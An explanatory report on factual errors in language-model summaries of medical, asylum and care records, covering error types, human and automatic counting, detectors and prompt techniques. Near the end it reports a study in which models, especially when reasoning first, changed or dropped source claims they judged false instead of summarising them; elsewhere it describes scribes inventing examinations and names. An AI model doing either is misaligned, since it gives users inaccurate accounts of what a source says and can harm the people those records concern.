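# Factual errors in language-model summaries of sensitive content: what prompts, fine-tuning and output guardrails can do

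## What goes wrong in a summary, and where can one intervene?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of writing, that generates text by predicting which word is likely to come next. One of its most common uses is summarisation, in which it produces a shorter version of a document or transcript, called the source. Doctors use summarisation tools called "AI scribes" to turn consultations into clinical notes. Immigration officials use one such tool to condense asylum interviews, and social workers use them for case notes. A single invented or missing fact in these records can harm the person concerned.

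Developers and buyers of these systems can try to reduce errors by writing better prompts, fine-tuning the model, or checking the summary after the model writes it. Most of the controlled evidence on these methods comes from medicine, and much of it comes from models that have since been replaced by stronger ones.

### How a model produces a summary

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The instructions and the source reach the model as one long sequence of tokens, the prompt. From that sequence the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, which one can write as

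*p*(next token | all tokens so far).

The system picks a token, appends it, and repeats the computation with the longer sequence until the summary is complete. The token probabilities depend on both the text in the sequence and the model's weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. The weights hold what the model has learned about subjects such as medicine, geography or the usual structure of a clinical note.

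Nothing in this loop compares the new token with the source. A high probability means that a token fits, and "normal" fits after "blood pressure" in a clinic note whether or not anybody took a reading, so a false sentence can be as fluent as a true one. Mistakes also carry forward because each token becomes part of the input for the next. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), a survey of causes and remedies, gives the example of a biography in which the model picks "doctor" where "lawyer" was right and then writes the rest to match the wrong profession. Lowering the temperature, which controls how often the system picks a less likely token, makes the output more predictable but doesn't check the facts.

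Language models sometimes rely on learned knowledge instead of the text in the prompt, but mishandling that text appears to be a more common source of errors in summaries, at least for models from early 2025 and before. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) cites several studies in which models reverted to stored knowledge although the relevant passage was in the prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes two mechanisms behind such lapses. Attention heads, the components that carry information forward from earlier text, can lose it during generation, and feed-forward layers can overwrite it with learned associations. However, the same paper found that four of five models followed a single passage in the prompt 94% to 100% of the time. In *HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark of model errors, 83% of unsupported statements in summaries by the more capable models came from mishandling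 the source and only 17% from bringing in an outside fact.

A system could avoid much of the garbling by copying whole sentences from the source (extractive summarisation). Language models normally put the content in new words instead (abstractive summarisation). *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), another survey, rates this as the riskier method because a paraphrase can turn a true statement into a false one. But copied sentences would rarely turn a rambling consultation into an orderly note, and they can also mislead if the summary omits a sentence that qualified them.

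### One short record and six errors

Take an invented record of a telephone consultation:

1. The patient's headaches began three weeks ago, in the same week that she started working nights.
2. She has not vomited and has no fever, but her sight has blurred twice.
3. She took propranolol for migraine until 2023 and now takes only paracetamol.
4. Penicillin gave her a severe rash when she was a child.
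5. The doctor tells her that regular sleep has helped some patients with similar headaches.

A summary of these five lines can go wrong in at least six ways.

| Error | In the summary | In the source |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | "Eye examination normal." | No examination took place. |
| Contradiction | "She has been vomiting." | She has not vomited (line 2). |
| Unsupported causal link | "Night work has brought on her headaches." | The two began in the same week; nobody names a cause (line 1). |
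| Outdated information given as current | "She takes propranolol." | She stopped in 2023 (line 3). |
| Overgeneralisation | "Regular sleep relieves headaches of this kind." | It has helped some patients (line 5). |
| Omission | No mention of penicillin | A severe rash in childhood (line 4) |

The first five are hallucinations, statements that the source contradicts or does not support. A summary without hallucinations is called faithful, or factually consistent. Omissions are different from hallucinations, because a summary can leave out the penicillin rash and still contain only supported statements.

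All of these errors have counterparts in real notes. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial scribes and found that two had written physical examinations into notes of telephone calls, much like the fabricated eye examination. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not, yet the note had an examination section describing the rash. When the patient's name was inaudible in a recording, one product supplied "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Fox and colleagues interpret the invented names and sexes as a general habit of filling a blank with something specific when it should be marked as unknown. They add that access to the patient's file would have reduced the need to guess.

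Contradictions include changed doses and substituted symptoms as well as reversed negations. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion paper to the audit, describes a note that assigned an uncle's medical history to the father. A note can also record a plan as already carried out. One patient still had to arrange an ECG (a heart tracing) with reception, but the note recorded it as done that day. In another of the audited consultations, the patient complained of inflamed knees and the examination found swelling and redness, but the note recorded that the patient denied both. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, considered such reversals the most worrying type of error they found, because a reader without the full consultation may be unable to tell which version is true. They all worked for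 a company that sells a scribe, and they had doctors check notes written by GPT-4, a model from 2023. Of the unsupported sentences the doctors marked, 43% were fabrications and about 30% were negations.

Research papers often divide hallucinations into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" ones. An intrinsic error contradicts the source. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of a summary that says an Ebola vaccine was rejected when the article says it was approved. The definition of "extrinsic" varies more. Cossio uses it for conflicts with training data or reality, while *HALoGEN* uses it for anything a reader could not infer from the source. The terms "fabrication" and "contradiction" avoid this ambiguity.

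Invented causal links are easy to miss because the facts they connect are both correct. For example, a summary might state that night shifts brought on a patient's headaches when the source records only that the patient works nights and has headaches. Asgari and colleagues have a separate class for errors in which the model speculates about the cause of a condition without explicit support. A similar error is presenting a diagnosis as settled when the doctor was still considering it.

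Errors of time are also hard to spot, since propranolol really is in the record. *EHRSummarizer* (2026), a design for software that summarises patient files, lists temporal error separately from hallucination and proposes tests involving discontinued medicines, old diagnoses and several hospital admissions. The older a file and the more authors it has, the more outdated facts it contains. Even a single conversation can contain one. In a consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, the clinician proposed a thumb splint but immediately chose a wrist brace instead, and notes from two products recorded the splint as the treatment given. They could find no published category for this failure, though the evidence for it comes from one consultation.

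The standard account of overgeneralisation comes from *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which defines it as a conclusion broader than the one in the original text and looks for three forms. A summary can drop the quantity from a finding and make a claim about a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"). It can put a past-tense result about one sample into the present tense. It can also turn a description into advice, for example by recommending a therapy because patients benefited from it. The first form was the most frequent. Summaries of personal records can make the same errors on a smaller scale, such as dropping "sometimes" or turning one bad night into insomnia.

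Omission is the hardest of the six to define, because a summary is meant to leave things out. Only the loss of a relevant fact counts, and people disagree about relevance. Some cases are hard to dispute. One of the audited scribes left out a working diagnosis of gastroenteritis that the doctor had told the patient, but kept the advice that followed from it. Omissions can also fall unevenly. *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, from the London School of Economics, reports that summaries of case notes more often omitted or softened women's needs than similar needs in men. No single summary would reveal that pattern, and readers have no sentence to question when a fact is missing.

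Errors differ in severity as well as in type. Asgari and colleagues call an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and minor otherwise. The definition can be applied to other fields by replacing "diagnosis or treatment" with "a decision about the person". Omitting the penicillin rash is a major error because another doctor might prescribe the drug. Dating the headaches to "about a month ago" would usually be a minor one.

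### Faithful is not the same as true

All these errors are departures from the source, whether or not the source is true. If the record says the patient stopped taking propranolol in 2023, but the patient misremembered and stopped only last month, a summary that gives 2023 is faithful to the record but false. Giving the correct date would be unfaithful because it appears nowhere in the record, and *HALoGEN* defines such a statement as a hallucination "even if factually correct".

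Doctors' summaries often contain true statements that the source notes don't support. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) had two medical annotators compare doctors' discharge summaries with the hospital notes, treating one section of the notes as the only ground truth. Many of the facts the annotators marked as unsupported were probably right, because the doctor knew them from elsewhere in the file or from a late change that nobody had written down. Hegselmann and colleagues say such additions are usually not errors when a doctor makes them. A model that learns to imitate them lacks the doctor's knowledge, so it makes them up.

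The strict standard is practical because an evaluator needs only the source and the summary to apply it, and need not find out what really happened to the patient. Its drawback is that a faithful summary repeats its source's mistakes. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), the specialists warned against carrying forward wrong information from a flawed source. An interpreter's mistake in an asylum interview would pass into the summary in the same way, and an evaluator could not detect it by comparing the summary with the transcript.

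### What makes the content sensitive

Medical notes, asylum interviews and care files contain private information that other people act on. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) warns that inaccurate notes from AI scribes could lead to inadequate or harmful treatment. The warning is based on tests with two simulated recordings, not on injuries to actual patients, but the tests produced notes that included "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses. In social work, the British Association of Social Workers' *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, who fear that mistakes in care records will affect decisions about people.

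Errors in a summary are more dangerous when the reader never sees the source. A doctor who later reads a clinical note normally has no recording of the appointment, and takes the examination section as something a colleague observed. Asylum cases are less clear-cut. In 2024 the British government piloted a tool that summarises asylum interviews, to speed up work that takes officials a substantial amount of time, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process*. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the responsible minister, Norris (2026), said that decision-makers must still read all the evidence in a claim. The Open Rights Group objects in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that a tool which generates new text can filter out facts that matter to the decision. Requiring officials to read all the evidence answers this objection only if they do so,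 and a tool meant to save reading time gives them a reason to skip some of it.

### Three places to intervene

In the expression *p*(next token | all tokens so far), better prompting changes the tokens after the bar, through clearer instructions or a few worked examples. It requires little beyond the time to write and test them. Fine-tuning changes *p* by training the weights further, either on example summaries to reproduce or on pairs of better and worse ones. It requires computing time, access to the weights and a supply of good examples. An output guardrail checks the finished summary with a detector, a program that judges whether the source supports each statement, without changing the prompt or *p*. This takes extra computation, and the detector raises some false alarms and may miss errors.

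To address the propranolol error, a prompt could tell the model to list only medicines the patient takes now. A fine-tuning set could include many records with discontinued drugs, each with a summary that handles them correctly, though whether such training helps depends heavily on the quality of the examples. Good examples take a lot of work. The two annotators who worked for Hegselmann and colleagues each needed 70 hours to mark the errors in 200 summaries. A guardrail would compare "She takes propranolol" with line 3 and flag, block or rewrite the sentence. An institution can use all three methods together.

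Confidentiality can limit the choice of model, regardless of accuracy. The strongest commercial models mostly run on their makers' computers, so using one means sending the record to another company. This is a problem even for researchers whose records no longer carry patients' names. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) explains that the user agreement for MIMIC, the collection of American hospital records from which Hegselmann and colleagues drew their notes, forbids passing the data to third parties, including online model services. PhysioNet strongly recommends running models locally, and tells anyone who uses a cloud service to verify that the provider doesn't keep the data, train on it or let employees read it. There is some basis for this caution, as the Ontario auditors describe how an unapproved transcription tool recorded a hospital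 meeting in 2024 and automatically sent notes with patients' details to current and former staff.

A hospital or ministry that keeps its records in-house needs a model that its own machines can run, usually one smaller than the leading commercial models. But it then has the weights and can train them, which is one reason institutions fine-tune small local models even though larger ones are available by subscription.

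## How are errors in a summary counted?

Testing whether a new prompt, a fine-tuned model or a guardrail reduces errors requires counting the errors with and without it. Published error rates for summaries range from below 1% to above 80%, and much of that gap comes from differences in how errors are counted.

### Experts reading sentence by sentence

In the standard method, people who know the subject compare each sentence of the summary with the source. They mark any sentence that no passage in the source supports, and usually record the type of error and how serious it is. To find omissions, they list what matters in the source and check that each item appears in the summary.

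Single readers miss errors, so most studies use at least two. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), two junior doctors reviewed each summary, and a senior emergency physician settled any disputes they couldn't resolve. The junior doctors agreed on more than 90% of judgements before discussing them. This is weak evidence that they detected errors reliably, because most sections of a summary contain no error, so two reviewers who marked almost nothing would also agree most of the time.

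Krippendorff's alpha is a stricter statistic that sets chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) used it to measure agreement among 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, who marked summaries phrase by phrase. When the annotators worked alone, alpha was sometimes as low as 0. After discussion, it rose to 0.75 for summaries that were either clean or clearly wrong, but it was only 0.58 when the annotators also had to pick out questionable ones. Automatic methods are therefore measured against human labels that vary between annotators.

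The larger problem is that checking by hand takes too long. At the pace of Hegselmann and colleagues' annotators, nobody can recheck every new version of a prompt.

### Matching words, meanings and medical terms

The oldest automatic scores compare a summary with a reference summary, usually one that a person wrote. ROUGE counts the words or short word sequences that the two have in common. A simple version is

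2 × shared words / (words in the summary + words in the reference).

Suppose the reference for the invented telephone consultation is "She has not vomited and has no fever", which has eight words. The summary "She has vomited and has no fever" reverses the finding about vomiting, but all seven of its words are in the reference, so it scores 2 × 7 / (7 + 8) = 0.93. "The patient denies emesis and is afebrile" means the same as the reference but shares only the word "and" with it, so it scores 2 × 1 / (7 + 8) = 0.13.

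BERTScore compares embeddings instead of words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a word in its context, so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. BERTScore pairs each word in one text with its closest match in the other and averages the similarities. This helps with "emesis", because its embedding is close to that of "vomited". But the missing "not" lowers the score only a little, because the other seven words still have close matches that keep the average high.

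Matching medical concepts is another way to deal with synonyms. A program looks up each term in a catalogue such as SNOMED CT, which links "emesis" and "vomiting" to the same concept, and then compares the concepts in the two texts. This method misses a reversed negation unless the program also records whether the patient has the symptom. It also misses an uncle's disease being attributed to the father, since the concept doesn't change. Latif, Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation*, list fidelity to the transcript among the properties that ROUGE-like scores miss, and split each note into single facts instead.

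Reference summaries also have faults. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* compared 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. All 98 had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. One note recorded the doctor's words "i think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis. The audit was strict, and many discrepancies were omissions that may be reasonable in a concise note. Even so, a summary that kept the doctor's uncertainty would lose points when scored against such a reference.

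### Programs that check the summary against the source

An entailment classifier takes two texts and estimates whether the first supports the second, so it can check a summary against its source without a reference summary. Given the line "She has not vomited", it should return a score near 1 for "No vomiting" and near 0 for "She has been vomiting". One widely used example is Vectara's Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), where a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. These classifiers can be very small. The open version of HHEM has 110 million parameters, so it can check thousands of summaries with little computing power.

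The other common detector is a language model used as a judge. It receives the source, the summary and an instruction to look for unsupported statements, and it can explain its verdict. Both kinds of detector can check a summary as a whole or one claim at a time. Checking each claim also locates the error, but it requires first splitting the sentences into claims correctly.

Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested both kinds on four collections of human-labelled summaries. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries that the detector passes and the share of hallucinated ones that it flags. Random guessing would score 50%.

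| Detector, judging whole summaries | Average over four collections | FaithBench only |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 65.8% | 52.6% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, the best small classifier | 73.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o as judge, with its best prompt on average | 77.4% | 62.5% |
| o3-mini as judge, with its best prompt on FaithBench | 75.0% | 68.8% |
| FaithJudge, with o3-mini as judge | not tested | 84.0% |

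No detector in the first four rows reached 78% on average. Scores in the FaithBench column are lower partly because Bao and colleagues selected texts on which popular detectors disagreed. Those detectors included HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o, which may lower their two scores further. Detectors should find ordinary summaries easier. The texts came mainly from news and meetings, so these figures don't establish how well the detectors handle medical notes. The judge models are also old, and a current model would probably do better.

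FaithJudge, built by Tamber and colleagues, shows a judge model nine other summaries of the same article, in which people have marked the hallucinations, before the model assesses a new summary. This works for a benchmark, where the articles stay the same and only the summarisers change. A hospital can't use it on a new patient's record, because nobody has annotated nine earlier summaries of that record.

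Even 84% leaves a large distortion when errors are rare. FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 clearly hallucinated summaries (81.3%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones (13.3%). If *r* is the true share of summaries with a hallucination, a detector with those rates will report

0.813 *r* + 0.133 (1 − *r*).

If 5% of summaries contained errors, the detector would flag about 17%, and three out of four flags would be false alarms. The false-alarm rate should be lower on easier texts, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of faithful summaries, two summarisers with true error rates of 1% and 3% can be very hard to tell apart.

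### Omissions are harder for judges to see

All of these detectors start from a statement in the summary, so an omitted fact gives them nothing to check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested this problem with 500 pairs of clinical notes. The two notes in a pair were identical except for one fact, which the researchers had removed, added or altered in one of them. They recorded how often an LLM judge gave the flawed note the lower score, counting a tie as half.

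When comparing a note with an intact version, eight versions of the judge were right 79% to 94% of the time for added or altered facts and 50% to 63% for omissions, where 50% is chance. In real use there is no intact version to compare with, and the judges did even worse without one. Two versions that looked for missing facts and answered yes or no flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete notes. Asking the judge eight times or rewording the instructions didn't solve the problem.

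The model did better when the researchers had it first list the facts in the transcript and then check each one against the note, so that it answered a specific question about each fact instead of a general one about whether anything was missing. This caught 24.6% of the flawed notes with 2.7% false alarms. A single prompt that combined both steps caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms. Both methods still missed most omissions, particularly where the note mentioned the fact a second time under another heading.

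This result may not generalise far. The eight basic judges answered without reasoning first, and one version based on a different model family caught about 20% of omissions with few false alarms. The researchers also run such judges commercially. But the gap between additions and omissions appeared in both model families, so an automatic score that includes omissions needs a list of expected facts to check the summary against. Doctors don't seem to share this weakness. In an earlier study that the same paper cites, physicians reviewing notes with planted errors caught omissions about as often as other errors.

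### Errors per sentence and errors per summary

The unit of counting can make the same set of notes look safe or alarming. Asgari and colleagues, whose 450 notes came from experiments with different prompts and workflows, found 191 hallucinated sentences among 12,999. That is 1.47% of sentences. A doctor, however, uses a whole note, and the average note had 29 sentences. Dividing 191 by 450 gives 0.42 hallucinated sentences per note. If the errors fell independently of one another, the share of notes with at least one would be

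1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 0.35.

If errors occurred independently, a rate of about 1.5% per sentence would mean that roughly one note in three contains a hallucination. Independence is doubtful, since one mistake can lead to another and some prompts produced worse notes than others. If the affected notes had two hallucinated sentences each on average, the share would fall to 21%. The share cannot exceed 42%, which would require every hallucinated sentence to be in a different note.

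Asgari and colleagues also report an omission rate of 3.45%, which is the share of sentences in the *transcripts* whose content should have reached the note but did not. A transcript is usually much longer than the note and includes greetings and small talk that no note should contain, which makes the percentage smaller. For a transcript of 100 sentences, 3.45% means three or four omissions per note. The omission rate can't be compared directly with the hallucination rate of 1.47%, which has a different denominator. It is a little over twice as high, but the difference per note was probably much larger.

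In their emergency-department study, Williams and colleagues counted how many summaries contained each type of error. They gave GPT-4 the doctors' notes from 100 visits and asked for a summary of each. Hallucinations appeared in 42% of the summaries and omissions in 47%, while 33% had no errors. The researchers also found what they called inaccuracies in 10% of the summaries, where the summary misreported information that was correct in the note. These would also count as hallucinations under the broader definition that includes contradictions.

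Most of the apparent thirtyfold difference between the rates of 42% and 1.47% comes from the use of different units. The reviewers' comments describe 48 hallucinations in the 100 summaries, or 0.48 per summary, which is close to the 0.42 per note that Asgari and colleagues found. The two studies used different sources and definitions, so the closeness may be partly luck.

Counting by summary gives the same result for a summary with one trivial error as for one with five dangerous errors. Williams and colleagues therefore had a senior physician rate the potential harm of each GPT-4 error from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average was 0.57, and only three errors scored 4 or more. In the worst case, the summary attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the actual diagnosis was migraine. Omissions had a higher average (0.67) than hallucinations (0.42), so a study that counts only invented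 statements can miss the more harmful kind of error. These ratings reflect one physician's judgement of what could have happened, not the patients' outcomes.

Severity grades also depend on clear instructions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that when two language models graded the importance of the same facts without clear instructions, their agreement was barely above chance. A different pair agreed fairly well when given a written rubric.

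### Which additions count as errors

Of the 48 hallucinations in the emergency-department summaries, 15 were guesses at words that the hospital had blacked out to protect patients' identities. Many others were follow-up appointments or advice about when to return that were often sensible but weren't in the doctor's note. When Williams and colleagues excluded these two groups, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%. Excluding the guesses is easy to defend, because the notes that doctors use have no words blacked out. Excluding the appointments and advice is more doubtful, because a later reader would believe the patient had received them.

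FaithBench labels a hallucination "benign" if the source doesn't support it but general knowledge or logic does, so that a reader would accept or even welcome it. It labels a statement "questionable" if people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination. All other hallucinations are "unwanted" because they either contradict the source or have no support anywhere.

Both the error rates and the ranking of the models depend on which labels count as errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an unwanted hallucination in 49% of its summaries. The figure rose to 62% when questionable hallucinations were included, and to 84% when benign ones were added too. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, went from 54% to 80%, so it did worse than Claude when only unwanted hallucinations counted but better when all three kinds did. These rates apply only to FaithBench's hard cases and are a poor guide to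 how often the models fail on ordinary texts.

Calling an added detail "benign" is reasonable when a news summary gives the country of a well-known city. The label works less well for summaries of records about a person, because a reader who knows what doctors usually find or advise still can't tell from that what happened in a particular appointment.

*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026), a study by Augnito's research team, is the most direct test of a looser definition. A language model wrote SOAP notes from 100 transcripts. SOAP is a standard clinical format that covers what the patient reports (subjective), what the examination finds (objective), the assessment and the plan. A model judge then checked each claim under two sets of rules. Under the strict rules, it flagged anything that nobody had said explicitly. Under the lenient rules, it accepted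 paraphrases, equivalent drug names and "medically reasonable" inferences, and it could consult medical catalogues, including SNOMED CT. The mean hallucination rate fell from 35.2% under the strict rules to 9.1% under the lenient ones. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

Part of that drop comes from removing clear false alarms. The strict judge had rejected "emesis" where the patient said "vomiting", "lisinopril" where the patient used the brand name Zestril, and "postprandial" for pain that came after eating. In each case the judge failed to recognise the same fact in other words, and even a strict definition of faithfulness would allow all three terms.

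Other changes let the lenient judge accept statements with no basis in the conversation. In the paper's sample case, the note advises considering a referral to a gastroenterologist if the symptoms persist. The doctor never mentioned a referral, but the judge accepted it as standard care. Williams and colleagues counted additions of this kind as hallucinations. The judge also accepted "alert, in no acute distress" as a usual phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, although the transcript contains no vital signs. It is less clear whether the diagnosis of peptic ulcer disease is an error. The doctor never named the disease but ordered a test for the bacterium that causes ulcers and prescribed a drug to protect the stomach. The note gives the diagnosis as settled, though a careful note might have recorded it as suspected.

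The same note has other details that the transcript doesn't support. It gives the patient's age as 54, which nobody mentioned and which could at best have come from his file. It also records a "15 pack-year history". Pack-years are years of smoking multiplied by packs per day, and the patient had said only that he smoked for about fifteen years. The paper's published breakdown of claims includes neither detail, so it doesn't show whether the lenient judge would have caught them.

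Vachhani and colleagues argue that their rules don't make the judge tolerant of real fabrications. In their breakdown, they support this with two examples that both judges rejected, a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides. Neither statement is in the sample note printed with the paper, and two blatant errors would be a weak test in any case. The match with the human annotators doesn't prove the point either, because the study compares only average rates, and two reviewers can each flag 10% of the claims without agreeing on any of them.

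The redefinition therefore has both effects, and we can't tell from the published averages how much of the 26-point drop comes from each. To find out, clinicians would have to label every claim, and someone would then have to count the real errors that the lenient judge accepted. Until then, 9% is best read as the error rate under rules that allow a model to add what a doctor would probably have thought.

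### The Vectara leaderboard

Vectara's leaderboard, the best-known public comparison of summarisers, takes the opposite approach to inference. It gives each model the same articles with a prompt that includes the words "Do not infer", then scores the summaries with HHEM. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals don't count as errors, but the leaderboard lists them separately so that readers can see if a model is skipping difficult articles.

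Vectara's original leaderboard, from 2023, used about 1,000 texts with a median length of roughly 217 words. By August 2025, its ten best models all had hallucination rates between 0.6% and 1.3%, too close to be informative. In late 2025 Vectara replaced it with a leaderboard of more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects that include medicine and law. Rates rose sharply, and the lowest at launch among models that answered at least 95% of the time was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3 Pro, then new and much more capable, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%. These figures are a year old, and developers have released stronger models since.

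Capable models are not necessarily less faithful just because their error rates are higher. They may draw more inferences, which the prompt forbids even when the inference is correct. Length may also matter, because the board counts summaries that contain errors, not individual errors. If 1% of sentences contain an error, a five-sentence summary has about a 5% chance of containing one and a fifteen-sentence summary about 14%. HHEM's own mistakes add uncertainty. If it wrongly flagged 3% of faithful summaries, a model that made no errors would still get an error rate of 3%.

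Vectara also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and it advertises both at the end of its announcement of the harder leaderboard. It keeps the articles private, which makes it difficult for developers to train their models on the test but also prevents outsiders from checking HHEM's ratings against the texts.

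## How far can prompts reduce errors?

Developers have tried to reduce errors through the prompt by telling the model to use only the source, letting it write "not mentioned", giving it a template, repeating key passages, listing the names to cover, and asking it to extract the facts before writing. Few researchers have tested these techniques one at a time. Most changed several instructions at once and compared the errors before and after, which can show that a prompt improved but not which instruction helped.

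### Restricting the model to the source

Most prompts for clinical notes tell the model, in some form, to use only what is in the transcript. Asgari and colleagues, for example, told GPT-4 not to add anything "that isn't specifically mentioned IN THE TRANSCRIPT". This instruction should make the model less likely to write "normal" after "blood pressure" when the transcript contains no reading.

This leaves open what the model should write when the note has a heading for an examination but no examination took place. Prompts therefore often offer an alternative to guessing, such as the marker "[NOT MENTIONED]" or the status "unknown". Others let the model drop the heading. *Trial Files*, which describes the use of ChatGPT to summarise clinical trials for doctors, told the model to output nothing on a topic that the abstract didn't report. Either option could prevent the fabricated eye examination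 in the invented telephone consultation. But if the model overlooks the penicillin rash and writes "Allergies: not mentioned", the reader is falsely assured that nobody raised the subject, which may be worse than leaving the heading out.

It is hard to tell how much the restriction reduces errors by itself. All the prompts that Asgari and colleagues print include it, so comparing them can't reveal its effect. It doesn't eliminate hallucinations, since leading models still produce them on Vectara's leaderboard, where the prompt forbids inference.

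### Templates and writing rules

A template that lists each kind of information that belongs in the note can reduce omissions. The most detailed evidence comes from Asgari and colleagues, who ran 18 experiments. In each one, GPT-4 wrote notes on 25 mock primary-care consultations, with the temperature set to 0. Two doctors compared every note with its transcript, and senior clinicians reviewed their labels and settled disagreements. The team revised the prompt or workflow between experiments. The counts below are totals for 25 notes.

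| Experiment | Hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3: first structured prompt | 4 major, 5 minor | 24 | 114 |
| 8: new template and style rules | 1 major, plus minor ones | 10 | 74 |
| 5: facts extracted first | 25 major, 29 minor | 47 | 188 |
| 6: first prompt for structured output | 4 in total | 61 | 130 |
| 11: last prompt for structured output | 3 in total, 2 of them major | 0 | 54 |

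The prompt in experiment 3 warned the model that every decision was "life or death" and told it not to name a cause for a condition unless the doctor had named one. It then listed general headings such as "History" and "Plan". Experiment 8 dropped both the warning and the rule about causes. Its template followed the SOAP format and explained what belonged under each heading. New style rules told the model to include all important negative findings (such as the absence of fever), preserve quantities, avoid generalising terms, and give the dose, frequency and purpose of each medicine. The model could call a problem's status "unknown" if the transcript didn't show whether it was active or past.

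The fall in major hallucinations from 4 to 1 could easily be chance. If each of the five errors were equally likely to occur in either experiment, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 1 would occur 37.5% of the time. The fall in major omissions from 24 to 10 is stronger evidence, since the same calculation gives about 2%. However, that figure assumes the errors are independent, and they may not be, because a single poor note can contain several.

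Both prompts restricted the model to the transcript and allowed "[NOT MENTIONED]", so neither instruction can explain the improvement. Asgari and colleagues attribute it to the style rules and the "unknown" status. The more detailed template may also have helped, and their design can't separate the effects of the three changes.

In experiments 6, 9, 10 and 11, the model had to return its note as JSON, a structured format with named fields that other software can read. A JSON note is easy to fit into a patient-record system, and a program can check that every field is present, though not that its content is right. Between experiments 6 and 11, the team added the style rules, limited the note to four headings, and redefined which problems the model should extract. Major omissions fell from 61 to 0, a drop far too large to be chance. Hallucinations were effectively unchanged, going from 4 to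 3.

These results probably overstate what the prompts would achieve on new patients. The team revised its prompts after seeing the errors on a set of 25 consultations, then scored the new prompts on the same set. It also singled out experiments 8 and 11 because they had the fewest errors. The senior clinicians who made the final decisions on errors were part of the scribe company's team. Not every revision helped. A new template-based method in experiment 16 produced more major hallucinations and minor omissions than experiment 8.

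### Extracting facts or reasoning before writing

The model can extract facts first, turning a rambling conversation into a list of short statements, and then write the note from that list. This should help because each step is simpler than the whole task, and a person or program can check the list.

In experiment 5 it had the opposite effect, as major hallucinations rose from 4 in experiment 3 to 25 and major omissions nearly doubled. Experiment 5 also did worse than the team's original prompt. The 54 hallucinated sentences in experiment 5 made up 28% of all those found in the 18 experiments, so the study's overall error rate partly reflects one failed method.

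Asgari and colleagues don't explain the failure, but the design may be the cause. A fact that the model leaves off the list is unlikely to reach the note, and a fact on the list may have lost its context. If line 3 of the invented consultation becomes "propranolol for migraine", the second step lacks the information that the patient stopped taking it in 2023.

Extracting quotes or key phrases before summarizing may do less harm when the model can still see the source. Lindskog, Öttl and colleagues (2026), in *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 on two parts of a medical consensus on knee rehabilitation. One prompt asked for a summary of the key recommendations. The other told the model to extract direct quotes or key phrases, sort them, and then write the summary, all in a single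 request that included the document. Three physiotherapists rated the summaries without knowing which method had produced each one. The longer prompt got somewhat higher ratings with GPT-5.1 and Gemini, but no difference was statistically significant. With only two documents and one summary per model and prompt, the study could have detected only a large effect. A consensus statement is also much better organized than a conversation, so the results may not apply to summaries of conversations.

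A related technique, chain-of-thought prompting, has the model reason in writing before it answers. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, found that this can make summaries much less faithful when the source conflicts with what the model has learned. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents that were identical except for the central claim, which was true in one and false or objectionable in the other. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a clearly separate disclaimer. On the false or objectionable versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful 66.7% of the time with a direct prompt and only 10.3% of the time when it reasoned first. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 69.6% to 54.3%. In its written reasoning, Claude often assessed whether the source was credible, although the task was only to report the source's claims. The researchers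 also tried a prompt designed to counter the problem, but the prompt didn't solve it.

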